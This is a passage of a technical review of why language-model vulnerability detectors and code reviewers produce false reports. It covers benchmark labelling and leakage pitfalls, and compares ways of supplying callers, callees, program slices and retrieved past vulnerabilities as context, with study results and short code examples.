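| KNighter (GPT-5.4) | 258 | 0.8% | 79.1% | 0.8% |
| LLMDFA (GPT-5.4) | 10 | 0% | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| Codex | 9 | 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The four scanners without a language model produced 531 of the 861 reports in the truncated-context category. These scanners follow data only as far as their rules allow, so their false reports are not hallucinations. Among the tools that use a language model, truncated context explains 330 of 4,008 false reports, or 8.2%. The overall figure of 14.60% therefore does not estimate how often language models invent facts about code they haven't seen.

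### How far to trust the attribution

Missing context also probably contributes to more false reports than these numbers show. Many false reports have more than one cause, but each received only one label, the first that applied in a fixed order. Misclassified program points came first, then truncated context and wrong control flow, then misread code, then departures from the prompt. If a tool mistook a harmless call for a sink and also failed to read the caller, the report counts only as a misclassified program point.

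Based on the published totals, truncated context therefore contributed to between 14.6% and 84.7% of the reports. The upper figure assumes that every report labelled as a misclassified program point or wrong control flow also involved truncated context. Nothing suggests that the true share is near that maximum, but the labels cannot rule it out.

The categories also don't match the definition of contextual hallucination. Li, Jiang and colleagues' largest category includes misunderstanding what a called function does, so GPT-4o's wrong guess about `erealloc` would probably count there and not under truncated context. An agent may also open the right caller and misread it, and its report could then look like a case of truncated context even though the model had the code.

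Another concern is that Codex did most of the labelling. The researchers checked 425 of its cause labels by hand and agreed with 87.76%. Most of the errors involved reports with several contributing causes, where the order of the categories matters. The researchers also checked 621 labels of whether a report was true or false, and agreed with 94.36%.

Codex also judged its own reports, and a model that produced a false report may well accept the same reasoning when judging it. The manual check reduces this risk somewhat. It covered up to five reports labelled true and five labelled false for each tool on each project, and Codex never had more than five of either, so the check should have included all 44 of its reports. Even if three of the 20 C and C++ reports that Codex labelled true were false, its false discovery rate would be 23%, still far below Claude Code's 74%.

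The small number of reports is a bigger limitation for Codex's exact rates. Two of 22 reports were false for C and C++, and seven of 22 were false for Java. If the reports were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 3% to 28% for C and C++ and about 16% to 53% for Java, so the difference between the languages may be due to chance. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, and another run might produce different reports.

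### How tests can mislead

Most published numbers come from tests on prepared samples, which take less work than checking thousands of reports. Flaws in these tests can leave false reports uncounted.

A test that uses only vulnerable code can't measure the false-alarm rate. Basic and Giaretta describe one such test, by Kouliaridis and colleagues, with 100 vulnerable samples. The best language model, Code Llama, detected 81 of the vulnerabilities, while the better of two conventional scanners flagged 29. A program that claimed every possible weakness in every sample would have beaten both. On a dataset with few vulnerabilities, a program can reach high accuracy without finding any. Risse and colleagues point out that a program that calls everything in BigVul safe is right 95.5% of the time.

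When a dataset's labels are wrong, false reports can be counted as correct. Risse and colleagues examined 100 functions labelled vulnerable in each of three datasets and found that 65 in DiverseVul, 47 in Devign and 39 in BigVul contained the vulnerability. More than half of Devign's wrong labels arose because its creators identified security fixes by searching for keywords in developers' notes. A model that flagged exactly the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul would score 100% precision, even though, going by this sample, about 61% of its reports would be false. Labels of "secure" are also uncertain, because they mean only that nobody has found a vulnerability yet.

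A model's score can depend heavily on the dataset. Basic and Giaretta cite a test by Ding and colleagues in which StarCoder2 had an F1 score of 68.26% on BigVul but 3.09% on PrimeVul, a newer dataset with stricter labelling. Training the model on PrimeVul raised the second score only to 18.05%. The datasets also differ in ways other than labelling, so bad labels may not explain the whole drop.

Even with correct labels, a single function rarely contains enough information to tell whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues suggest giving the model the whole repository, or having it construct a surrounding program in which the function would be vulnerable. An evaluator could then compare that program with the real one. This would test the model's claims about the callers, whereas scoring against a yes-or-no label also credits lucky guesses.

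#### Vulnerable and patched pairs

A stricter test gives the model two versions of a function, from before and after a security fix. The versions are nearly identical, so a model that relies on suspicious names or dangerous-looking operations will flag both. An earlier study by Risse and Böhme found that leading detection techniques were only slightly better than random guessing at telling such versions apart.

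Recent general models do somewhat better. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, gave four models 64 pairs involving use-after-free bugs:

| Model | Patched versions flagged | Pairs with both versions flagged | Vulnerable versions with the right weakness type | Answers with uncheckable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 44% | 16% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 38% | 33% | 13% | 28% |
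| Sonnet-5 | 46% | 42% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemma-4-26b | 74% | 58% | 3% | 22% |

GPT-5.5 gave the right yes-or-no answer 60% of the time, which, with its 49% false-alarm rate, implies that it flagged about 69% of the vulnerable versions. Its verdict therefore changed after the fix in only a minority of cases. The model also rarely named the right weakness. Gemma-4-26b, a smaller open model, was right 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

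These false-alarm rates should not go into the formula for a whole repository, because they come from patched functions. Those are among the hardest safe functions to judge, since each was vulnerable until someone changed a few lines. The false-alarm rate could be 49% on them and much lower on ordinary code. A patched function may also contain another vulnerability that the fix did not touch, and the test would count a correct report of it as false.

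#### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Even when models are tested on pairs of vulnerable and patched code, a yes-or-no score gives credit for a correct verdict with a wrong explanation. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by testing ten models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 114 vulnerabilities and their patched versions. The models had to name the root cause, and GPT-5 compared their answers with diagnoses that human experts had verified. The reasoning was wrong in 30.3% of correct verdicts.

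In one example, a function reads past the end of a buffer because of a call to `strncpy`. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified the function as vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a different call, `sprintf`, and labeled the use of `strncpy` "good practice". A developer who followed this advice would change the wrong line and leave the vulnerability in place.

Missing context is unlikely to be the main explanation here, because Lu and colleagues supplied callers up to three levels away, callees, type definitions and global variables. They found that the most common errors were in understanding the code and in logic. However, their scoring could miss some false reports. If a model calls a patched function vulnerable but its explanation leaves out the repaired flaw, the answer can count as correct, even if the model invented a different flaw.

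Hu and colleagues report a higher figure, with fabricated or uncheckable claims in about 60% of correct verdicts, but they measure something different. Lu and colleagues check only whether the model found the root cause, while Hu and colleagues count any unsupported step in its reasoning. The stricter standard is useful for studying how models reason, but it exaggerates the practical problem, because a report that names the right flaw can be worth reading despite a mistaken detail.

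#### Memorised vulnerabilities

A model may have learned public vulnerabilities in training, along with their descriptions, patches and discussions, so a test on old CVEs can measure memory as well as the ability to review code. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of pitfalls in security research with language models, found data leakage in 57% of the papers it considered. It also describes an experiment that trained models on increasing portions of the test data from Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul. Even partial leakage raised the scores considerably.

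It is less clear how much memory inflates the scores of current commercial models. *JavaVulBench* (2026) divides its test set by whether the CVE appeared before or after a model's training cutoff. For the most capable models, up to 59% of the test set was old enough to be in the training data. The four strongest commercial models all scored higher on the newer vulnerabilities, whereas a large advantage from memory should have made them score lower. *JavaVulBench* suggests that the older vulnerabilities may be harder. That difference in difficulty could hide a real benefit from memory, and the comparison used only 200 samples.

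A model's memory of past vulnerabilities can also cause false reports. When Hu and colleagues gave Sonnet-5 the Linux function `kvm_ioctl_create_device`, the model cited a CVE from 2019 and flagged both the vulnerable and the patched versions. A model that recognises a function by name may recall that it once had a vulnerability without noticing that someone has since fixed it. Sonnet-5 cited outside knowledge of this kind in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong. The other three models almost never cited such knowledge.

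Li, Jiang and colleagues reduced the risk that models would rely on memory by using recent code. In 21 of their 24 projects, the version they tested was newer than the reported training cutoffs of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Much of the code in a new version is still old, so this does not rule out memory altogether. The researchers also read the agents' session logs and found no sign that the agents relied on remembered CVE records or patches.

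### Hallucination rates in review comments

None of these studies directly measures how often a review contains a contextual hallucination. The closest figures come from research on general code review, where only a small share of the comments concern security.

Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam checked 264 comments from each of three small models they had trained for code review, and classified 42.8% to 47.0% of the comments as hallucinations. About a quarter of all comments contradicted the code change. In one, the model recommended replacing the name `orderPathKey`, which appeared nowhere in the change. The hallucination category also includes comments that contradict themselves or describe the change instead of reviewing it, but it excludes comments marked "unsure", which are the most likely to contain contextual hallucinations.

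Newer models do better. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues collected 143 comments by Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 on 97 pull requests at the software company Atlassian. Annotators found that 32 of the comments (22%) made at least one claim that the code change did not support. Some of those claims may be true of the wider repository, so the share of comments with false claims about unseen code could be well below 22%. Better models probably explain part of the improvement, but the two studies also used different code and definitions.

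In Hu and colleagues' table of security reviews by models from 2026, between 19% and 34% of answers relied on uncheckable claims about called functions or project conventions that the input did not show. The problem has therefore persisted through several generations of models. GPT-5.6-sol made such claims more often than GPT-5.5, although it flagged fewer patched functions.

An uncheckable claim may still be true, and it does not always lead to a report. Sonnet-5 labeled the Linux function `disk_seqf_stop` safe on the grounds that the kernel always calls it with a valid argument, but nothing in the input showed this. If the claim is wrong, Sonnet-5 missed a vulnerability.

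## Adding callers, callees and retrieved text to the prompt

The most direct way to replace guesses about unseen code is to put that code in the prompt. A script can collect it before the model runs, so the model needs no tools to find it.

### Building the prompt

The procedure has five steps, each with its own choices:

1. Parse the repository at the version under review. A parser lists every function and the calls inside it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CTX-Coder*, used Doxygen, a documentation generator that can do this for C and C++ without compiling the project. For projects over 100 MB, they parsed only the directory of the reviewed function and its two parent directories. This saves time but can leave out callers elsewhere.
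2. Follow the calls. The script collects the functions that the reviewed code calls, the functions that call it, or both, up to a chosen number of steps (the *depth*). For `load_invoice` in the billing website, one step up is enough to find `invoice_page` and its check for digits.
3. Add the definitions that the code relies on, such as types, macros, constants and global variables. Build settings can matter too, as with the JasPer overflow that depends on `HAVE_VLA`.
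4. Cut the collection down to size. The script can skip standard library functions, which the model probably knows, and take the nearest functions first. Wang and colleagues kept at most ten. A more selective method keeps only a *slice*, the statements that can affect a chosen line.
5. Put what remains in the prompt, with labels that say which function is under review and where the other pieces come from.

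Depth has a large effect on length. If every function calls *b* others, the number of callees down to depth *d* is *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*. The dataset built for *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* has about eight callees for each reviewed function. Assume that each callee takes up 300 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text:

| Depth | Callees | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2,400 |
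| 2 | 72 | 21,600 |
| 3 | 584 | 175,200 |

In real projects, the added code grows more slowly because functions share callees and many calls go to the standard library. In a test by Li, Xu and colleagues, two levels of callees and the related definitions averaged 13,249 tokens after trimming, compared with 1,574 for the reviewed functions themselves.

The direction in which a script searches the call graph matters as much as the depth. Including callees can correct a wrong assumption about what a called function does, as with `erealloc`, and including callers can correct one about where data comes from. But ruling out the false memory leak in `create_cache` requires seeing `destroy_cache`, which the reviewed function never calls. To find it, a script has to go up to the caller and then down two steps through the caller's cleanup code. A script that only goes up through callers and down through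 callees from the reviewed function would miss `destroy_cache` at any depth.

One unsafe caller is enough to make a report true, so a reviewer can dismiss the report only after ruling out every caller. Suppose 40 functions call `load_invoice` and the prompt has room for ten, all of which check the number. Those ten are not enough to conclude that the function is safe, because any of the other 30 might skip the check. The prompt should therefore state how many callers it leaves out.

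### Context and precision in the CORRECT study

Li, Xu and colleagues built the CORRECT test because they suspected that missing context had made language models look worse than they are. It contains 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from 364 projects, and the main results come from 400 of them. The researchers tested 13 models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. The models received each function with its callees to depth two, plus the macros, types, global variables and imports it needed.

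The prompts did not include callers because the researchers thought existing methods for inferring what callers guarantee were too limited. Instead, they marked parameters unrelated to the flaw and told the models to ignore them. They also described the true weakness type and marked the relevant lines with the comment "//potential". These hints make the task much easier than an ordinary review, in which nobody knows whether there is a flaw or where it is.

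Given only the function, most models were 50–55% accurate, about the same as guessing, and had similar precision. With the context and hints, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67% accuracy and nearly 80% precision. Models flagged both the vulnerable and the patched version in about 10% of pairs, which Li, Xu and colleagues used to estimate how often models still called patched code vulnerable. Random guessing would flag both versions in 25% of pairs. Recall remained below 50%, so even the best models missed most of the vulnerabilities.

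The scoring also changed, so it is hard to say how much of the gain in precision comes from context. The function-only results count every "vulnerable" verdict on patched code as false. In the stricter of CORRECT's two scoring modes, a verdict on patched code counts as false only if the model reports the repaired flaw or objects to the repair itself. If the model reported a different issue, the researchers told it to ignore that issue and try again, up to four times. GPT-4o's false report of a memory leak in `enl_ipc_get` would probably not count against it under this rule, because the repaired flaw was a buffer overflow. CORRECT therefore gives good evidence that models with context often recognise a repair, but little evidence of how many unrelated vulnerabilities they invent.

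#### Why false reports remained

To find out why models still rejected some repairs, Li, Xu and colleagues read the cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 disagreed about patched code. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong in 21 of them. It missed the patch in two, and in the other 19 it detected the patch but classified it as incomplete. DeepSeek-V3 was wrong in 16 cases, missing the patch in six.

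One of the overlooked patches fixed a division by zero (CVE-2022-39318). The developers had added a check that the number of packets was above zero, but DeepSeek-V3 reported that the code had no such check. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes were usually subtler. In six cases it reached the right conclusion and then reversed it as its reasoning continued. For example, when reviewing a Linux function that sends messages between processes, it first found that the code blocked unauthorised messages, then raised doubts about what the identifiers meant and changed its verdict.

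Most of these errors are about code that was already in the prompt, so they are not contextual hallucinations, and a longer prompt would probably not prevent them. The sample is small, though, and excludes cases in which both models made the same mistake.

### Lira and colleagues' test of recall

A later study, *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict CORRECT. It tested four inexpensive models on 509 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Python, giving them the function alone, with its direct callees, or with its direct callers. Adding callees roughly doubled the length of the C prompts, from 2,367 tokens to 4,785, and adding callers increased it to 4,586.

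The researchers compared the three kinds of prompt for each model, which makes 12 comparisons. Only three showed a statistically significant difference:

| Model | Functions compared | Vulnerabilities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 237 | 73.8% with code alone, 54.0% with callees |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 129 | 46.5% with callees, 68.2% with callers |
| GPT-5 Mini | 213 | 87.8% with code alone, 77.0% with callers |

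Two of the three significant differences favour less context, though Lira and colleagues conclude that all three do. The third is between prompts with callees and prompts with callers, which were almost equally long, so the content of the added code probably mattered more than its length. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant differences.

The study cannot show whether context reduces false reports, because every function in the test was vulnerable, so its "accuracy" is just recall. GPT-4.1 Mini recognised fewer vulnerabilities when the prompt included callees. The extra code may have made it worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code, or less likely to flag any code at all.

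The effect on precision depends on how many safe functions the model flags. Suppose GPT-4.1 Mini flags 70% of safe functions with code alone, and adding callees reduces this to 30%. On a test with equal numbers of safe and vulnerable functions, precision would rise from 51% to 64% despite the loss of recall. If adding callees reduced false alarms only to 65%, precision would fall to 45%. Lira and colleagues' results are compatible with both scenarios, so they don't show whether callees raise or lower precision.

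The high scores with code alone also need explaining, since Risse and colleagues found that a function's own code was never enough to identify the flaw in their sample. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 402 of 408 vulnerabilities from the function alone. The model may have flagged nearly everything, or remembered some of the published CVEs. Flagging nearly everything would not fully account for the score, because a reviewer who checked 237 of the model's explanations judged that 228 gave the right weakness, location and cause. But a model can explain real flaws well and still invent flaws in safe code.

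#### A bug that needs both functions

One of Lira and colleagues' examples shows what context can reveal. It comes from libgit2, a library for working with Git repositories (CVE-2016-10129), and involves two functions in different files. In simplified form:

```c
/* git_pkt_parse_line, when it receives an empty packet */
*head = NULL;
return 0;

/* add_push_report_sideband_pkt, which calls it */
error = git_pkt_parse_line(&pkt, ...);
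if (error < 0) goto done;
if (pkt->type == GIT_PKT_ERR) ...
```

The first function may set the result to null deliberately, to indicate that there is no packet. The second function seems careful because it checks for an error before using the result, but the check misses an empty packet, which produces a null pointer and a return value of 0, meaning success. The second function then continues, tries to read `pkt->type`, and crashes.

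A model that sees only one of the functions has to guess what the other does. Adding the caller's code to the prompt could also prevent a false report. If the caller did check `pkt` for null, its code would show that the first function's behaviour was harmless.

### Selecting and placing the context

*Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, from February 2026, tests safe functions as well as vulnerable ones. It first added unprocessed callers, callees and global variables to the input of two older code models, CodeBERT and UniXcoder. Accuracy fell in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points.

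The share of functions the models flagged changed more than their accuracy did. On the PrimeVul dataset, UniXcoder's recall fell from 69% to 56%, and its false-alarm rate (the share of safe functions it flagged) fell from 56% to 48%. CodeBERT's recall rose from 63% to 73%, and its false-alarm rate rose from about 57% to 68%. The false-alarm rates here and below are calculated from the published accuracy and recall, given that half the functions are safe. Both models could read at most 1,024 tokens in this test, including the function itself, so the result is weak evidence about current models with much longer inputs.

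In the paper's system, CPRVul, GPT-4.1 writes a short security profile of each caller, callee and global variable. A caller's profile, for instance, describes where the caller's data comes from and whether the caller cleans it. GPT-4.1 then ranks the profiles by relevance to the reviewed function, and the highest-ranked ones go into the prompt. Qwen2.5-Coder, a smaller model trained on written explanations of why functions are vulnerable or safe, then judges whether the function is vulnerable.

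On PrimeVul, the full system and its variants performed as follows:

| Version | Accuracy | Recall | Safe functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, context after the function | 67.8% | 68.2% | 33% |
| Context before the function | 65.6% | 71.7% | 40% |
| Context as comments inside the function | 64.6% | 68.1% | 39% |
| No profiling or selection | 65.4% | 75.3% | 44% |
| No training on explanations | 52.5% | 69.6% | 64% |

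Profiling and selection barely changed accuracy but reduced false reports. With them, the system flagged 33% of safe functions instead of 44%, but it found fewer of the vulnerabilities. The reductions in false reports were smaller on the other two datasets, from 40% to 32% on CleanVul and from 31% to 29% on TitanVul.

Placing the context after the function gave the best accuracy on all three datasets, by 1.5 to 3.2 points. The paper suggests that the model benefits from reading the function first and then using the context as supporting evidence. The differences are small enough that another model might do better with a different order.

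Training on explanations made by far the largest difference. Without it, CodeBERT and UniXcoder were less accurate when given the selected context than when given the function alone. CPRVul's 11-point advantage over those models on PrimeVul therefore does not measure what context contributes.

The benefit also depended on the type of weakness. PrimeVul's test set has 24 safe functions related to permissions and access control. UniXcoder, given only the function, flagged 16 of them, while CPRVul flagged five. Developers often put permission checks in callers, which may be why context helped so much here. For double frees, in which a program releases the same memory twice, CPRVul did worse than UniXcoder on TitanVul. To find a double free, a model has to work out the order in which parts of the program run, which a list of related functions doesn't provide.

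CPRVul also introduces a source of error. If GPT-4.1 wrongly writes that a caller cleans its data, the model that gives the verdict receives this mistake as fact. Including the relevant lines of the caller alongside the profile might let that model detect the mistake.

### When more text makes reviews worse

Extra context can hurt because it lengthens the prompt or because much of it is irrelevant. The evidence on length comes mainly from smaller models. Wang and colleagues trained several models to detect vulnerabilities and grouped the test cases by the number of lines in the function and its context. The F1 score of Qwen 2.5 14B was 24% lower on cases with 150 to 299 lines than on cases with fewer than 150, and the scores of most 7-billion-parameter models were over 40% lower.

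But the long and short cases involve different functions. Code with many related functions may be harder to review at any prompt length. The F1 score also doesn't show whether false reports or missed vulnerabilities caused the drop. A better test would keep the function and the relevant caller fixed and add increasing amounts of unrelated code.

Long prompts can also make a model fail altogether. In the CORRECT study, one 7-billion-parameter model repeated itself endlessly or ignored the required format in 32% of outcomes. The prompts that led to these failures averaged 12,289 tokens, about twice the average for other prompts. Larger models failed this way less often.

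The best evidence for newer models comes from *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026), which tested four models on about 150 files of a program that forwards requests to language models. The program's source code was public and may have been in the models' training data, but its vulnerabilities were not public at the time, so the models are less likely to have memorised them. The models worked as agents and could open other files themselves, so the experiment tested whether supplying context in advance still helps.

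The table compares a detailed security prompt alone with two versions that add context. The first adds excerpts from the project's documentation and configuration, chosen without regard to data flow. The second also adds callers, callees, likely sources and sinks, and guards. Each cell gives the share of reports that were false or that reviewers could not confirm, then the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities per run.

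| Model | Prompt alone | With documents and configuration | With everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.5% (86.5) | 6.6% (84.0) | 9.4% (83.5) |
| Composer-2.5 | 11.2% (91.5) | 16.2% (69.0) | 18.3% (77.5) |
| GLM-5.1 | 28.4% (71.5) | 14.8% (31.5) | 20.0% (32.0) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 20.8% (21.0) | 17.8% (17.5) | 25.4% (22.5) |

All four models had a higher share of false reports when given everything than when given only documents and configuration. GPT-5.5 made about six false reports per run with the prompt alone and about nine with everything. That increase could be chance, because each version was run only twice and results varied even between runs of the same version. With everything, GPT-5.5 confirmed 98 vulnerabilities in one run and 69 in the other.

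Documents and configuration halved GLM-5.1's share of false reports, but the model also found fewer than half as many real vulnerabilities. These results are hard to interpret because the runs with the prompt alone cost about $71 each, compared with $13 for those with documents and configuration. The model probably did much less work in the cheaper runs. Composer-2.5 shows a similar gap in cost. The comparison is clearer for GPT-5.5 and Gemma, whose costs barely changed.

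Galea Curmi and Wilde report that adding a call graph made with CodeQL to a detailed prompt raised the number of vulnerabilities Gemma found from 21 to 25.5 per run, but also raised its share of false reports from 20.8% to 32.9%. GPT-5.5's share of false reports fell slightly, from 6.5% to 5.3%, but it found fewer vulnerabilities. The study's headline result is that the call graph nearly doubled Gemma's findings, from 13 to 25.5 per run, with almost no change in the share of false reports. That comparison uses a minimal prompt as its baseline, so it also includes the benefit of better instructions.

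These agents could already look up callers, so the added text often repeated what they could find themselves. A model that receives a single function and has no tools stands to gain much more from added context, so these results don't show that added context is harmful in general.

### Retrieving past vulnerabilities instead

Adding material to a prompt is often called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. The term covers fetching code from the repository under review and fetching descriptions of vulnerabilities in other code, but only code from the repository can supply a missing caller.

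Even within the repository, the search method matters. A search for the name `load_invoice` finds its caller, `invoice_page`, because the caller's code has to contain that name. A search for similar code may instead return `load_receipt`, which also pastes a number into a query but doesn't affect whether `load_invoice` is safe.

Du, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Vul-RAG*, developed an influential system that retrieves past vulnerabilities. It works in three stages:

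1. A language model reads known vulnerabilities and their fixes, and writes down what the code was for, what caused the flaw, and how the developers fixed it.
2. Given a new function, the system describes its purpose and looks for past vulnerabilities in code with a similar purpose.
3. For each match, a model checks whether the new function has the same cause and whether it already contains the fix. If it has the cause without the fix, the system reports a vulnerability.

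Suppose Vul-RAG reviews `load_invoice` and retrieves an old SQL injection. The recorded cause is a value pasted into a query, and the recorded fix is a check on that value. `load_invoice` also pastes a value into a query, but its check is in `invoice_page`, so the system would report a vulnerability. The retrieved description is accurate, but it makes the false report look better supported.

Du and colleagues reported that Vul-RAG judged both the vulnerable and the patched function correctly in more than twice as many pairs as the best earlier technique. Its descriptions also raised people's accuracy at finding vulnerabilities from 60% to 77%. However, when a CVE affected several functions, the researchers put one in the test set and the others in the training data used to build the collection of descriptions. Vul-RAG could therefore sometimes retrieve a description of the vulnerability it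 was supposed to find.

*Revisiting Vul-RAG* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer, 2026), a replication, had less encouraging results with a range of open models on 586 pairs from the Linux kernel. The best models judged both versions correctly in 29% of pairs, while random guessing would get 25%. Model size made little consistent difference, and the 4-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 both scored 25%. The best published result for Vul-RAG on this benchmark was 32%, with GPT-4o.

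Kaniewski and colleagues found that the system did worst on improper input validation (CWE-20). They explain that programs usually spread validation over several places, so a description of one function can't capture it. They also note a cause of false reports unrelated to callers. When developers have fixed a flaw differently from the fix in the collection, the system fails to recognise the repair.

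Past vulnerabilities can also direct a model to the wrong part of the code. Li, Xu and colleagues searched for code similar to `enl_ipc_get` and retrieved a function for reading USB data in which a multiplication could overflow and defeat an input length check. They warn that this example could lead GPT-4o to treat the length of `msg_data` as a possible flaw, although callers always supply enough bytes. The retrieved function comes from another project and contains no information about those callers.

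## Choosing context with static analysis

Static analysis can select context more precisely than a script that adds all the nearby callers and callees, which can fill a prompt and still leave out a relevant line. Starting from the suspicious operation, an analyser can find the lines that affect it, however far away they are, and drop the rest.

### From the sink back to its sources

The analyser needs a call graph and a *data-flow graph*, which links each line that sets a value to the lines that use it. A program called a slicer starts at the sink and follows these links backwards, keeping every line it reaches. Suppose a scanner flags `find_orders`, the function that pastes a customer number into an SQL query, in the shop whose web page converts the number with `int`:

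1. The slicer starts at the sink, `db.execute(query)`.
2. It keeps the lines that build `query`. One of them uses the parameter `customer_id`.
3. The call graph shows that `orders_page`, in another file, calls `find_orders`. The slicer keeps that call, including the argument that becomes `customer_id`.
4. The argument comes from `request.args`, which is a source, so this branch of the search ends.
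5. The slicer also follows `db` to the file that opens the database connection.

The model then receives this slice along with the scanner's warning:

```python
# pages.py, in orders_page
find_orders(db, int(request.args["customer"]))

# orders.py, in find_orders
query = "SELECT id, placed_on, total FROM orders"
query += f" WHERE customer_id = {customer_id}"
if newest_first:
    query += " ORDER BY placed_on DESC"
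rows = db.execute(query)

# database.py
db = sqlite3.connect("shop.db")
```

The loop that formats the orders is gone because it can't affect the query. The context now shows that the value comes from a visitor, that `int` converts it first, and that `db` is an ordinary database connection. It still doesn't show whether an attacker can reach the running program.

A slicer that follows only values would miss some guards. In the billing website, `invoice_page` rejects any invoice number that fails `isdigit()`, but the check doesn't change the number, so the slicer would leave it out and show the model an unguarded path from the web request to the query. To catch such checks, a slicer also has to follow *control dependence*, where the outcome of one line determines whether another runs. The call to `load_invoice` runs only if the check passes, so the slicer would then include the check.

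Keeping only the functions on the call path from source to sink can also hide a check. *VULSOLVER* (Li, Su et al., 2025) gives the example of a web page that reads a file chosen by the visitor. The calls run from `doGet` through `read` and `readFile` to `readString`, none of which checks the file name. The check is in a helper, `getPath`, which `read` calls first. It rejects names containing "..", the usual way to escape from a folder. `getPath` finishes before the program reads the file, so it is not on the call path.

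VULSOLVER includes such helpers. It uses a model to check, one call at a time, whether the call can happen and whether its argument can still be dangerous, then passes the conclusion to the next step. On 1,023 cases from the OWASP Benchmark, a set of short artificial Java programs, it found every vulnerability and was 97.85% accurate, which works out to about 22 false reports.

### Filtering a scanner's warnings

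Many systems use a model to judge warnings from a conventional scanner. Each warning gives the sink and the suspected weakness type, and sometimes the whole path to the sink. Such a filter can remove false reports but cannot find vulnerabilities that the scanner missed.

*Utilizing Precise and Complete Code Context to Guide LLM* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) presents an early example, LLM4FPM. Its predecessor, LLM4SA, gave the model whole functions, which included irrelevant code and omitted relevant code defined elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, the calling function has a list of ten cases, only one of which matters to the warning. In another, a function copies 100 characters into a buffer that holds either 50 or 100, depending on a constant defined in a different file. A model cannot tell that the copy is safe without seeing that file.

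LLM4FPM uses Joern, a tool that turns source code into a graph, and adds links that Joern leaves out, such as those from a call's arguments to the callee's parameters. It also maps which files refer to one another, so it can load the files relevant to a warning without analysing the entire project each time. It queries the model, Qwen2.5-32B, five times and uses the majority answer.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 7,194 warnings about Juliet, a collection of artificial C and C++ programs, and then removed one component at a time:

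| Version | False warnings dismissed (of 1,100) | Real bugs not confirmed (of 6,094) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 990 | 22 |
| Whole files instead of slices | 804 | 53 |
| Slices from the flagged file only | 531 | 139 |

Both components helped, but finding code in other files helped more. Without it, the system failed to dismiss more than half of the false warnings.

The full system's F1 score of 98.9% overstates how well it removes false reports. About 85% of these warnings were real, so a filter that dismissed nothing would score 92%. Some of Juliet's functions also have names like `CWE121_good`, which could reveal whether the code is vulnerable.

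The researchers checked a random sample of 50 warnings from popular open-source projects and confirmed that 43 were false. LLM4FPM had dismissed 37 of those 43 (86%). The researchers could not determine whether the remaining seven warnings in the sample were real bugs. With no confirmed bugs, the sample can't show how many real bugs LLM4FPM would dismiss.

#### ZeroFalse

*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) starts from CodeQL warnings, which list the steps that data takes from source to sink. It retrieves the code for each step, fills in the lines between steps in the same function, and adds arguments and return values where the path crosses into another function. The prompt also contains 10 to 20 rules for the suspected weakness type, including a list of operations that people often mistake for sanitisers.

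The published precision and recall treat a false warning as the thing to detect, which makes them easy to misread. A precision of 100% means that the model dismissed no real vulnerabilities, but many false warnings may remain. The table converts the results for OpenVuln, a set of 58 CodeQL warnings from seven Java projects, into the usual terms, using counts calculated from the published rates.

| Filter | False warnings dismissed (of 35) | Real vulnerabilities dismissed (of 23) | Precision of what remains |
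|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 39.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 0 | 46.0% |
| Grok 4 | 30 | 0 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 0 | 88.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33 | 5 | 90.0% |

The small open model gpt-oss-20b has the highest precision but discards more than a fifth of the real vulnerabilities. GPT-5 is almost as precise and discards none. But the test includes only 23 real vulnerabilities, so a filter that dismisses 12% of real vulnerabilities in the long run would have about a 5% chance of dismissing none of these. The false warnings also have limited variety, since 29 of the 35 come from two projects in which every CodeQL warning was false.

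It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better context. GPT-5's F1 score rose from 0.621 with a simpler prompt, which showed five lines on either side of each step, to 0.955 with the full prompt. But the full prompt adds the path, the rules and a checklist all at once. The researchers also ran both prompts on 1,974 warnings from the OWASP Benchmark, where the programs are so short that even the simpler prompt included the whole file. GPT-5's score on these warnings rose only from 0.758 to 0.811. This suggests that missing code accounts for much of the difference on real projects, although the two sets of warnings differ in other ways.

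The full prompt did not help every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on OpenVuln fell from 0.615 to 0.372 because, with that prompt, it rarely dismissed a warning. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) notes that CodeQL produced no false warnings for two of the ten weakness types in the OWASP test, so the results don't show whether a model can reject false warnings of those types.

#### Leaving the decision to the analyser

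A newer filter, *Memoir* (2026), stores patterns from past false warnings and checks whether they apply to each new warning. It outperformed ZeroFalse on a set of human-verified CodeQL warnings. Like ZeroFalse, it relies on a model's judgement.

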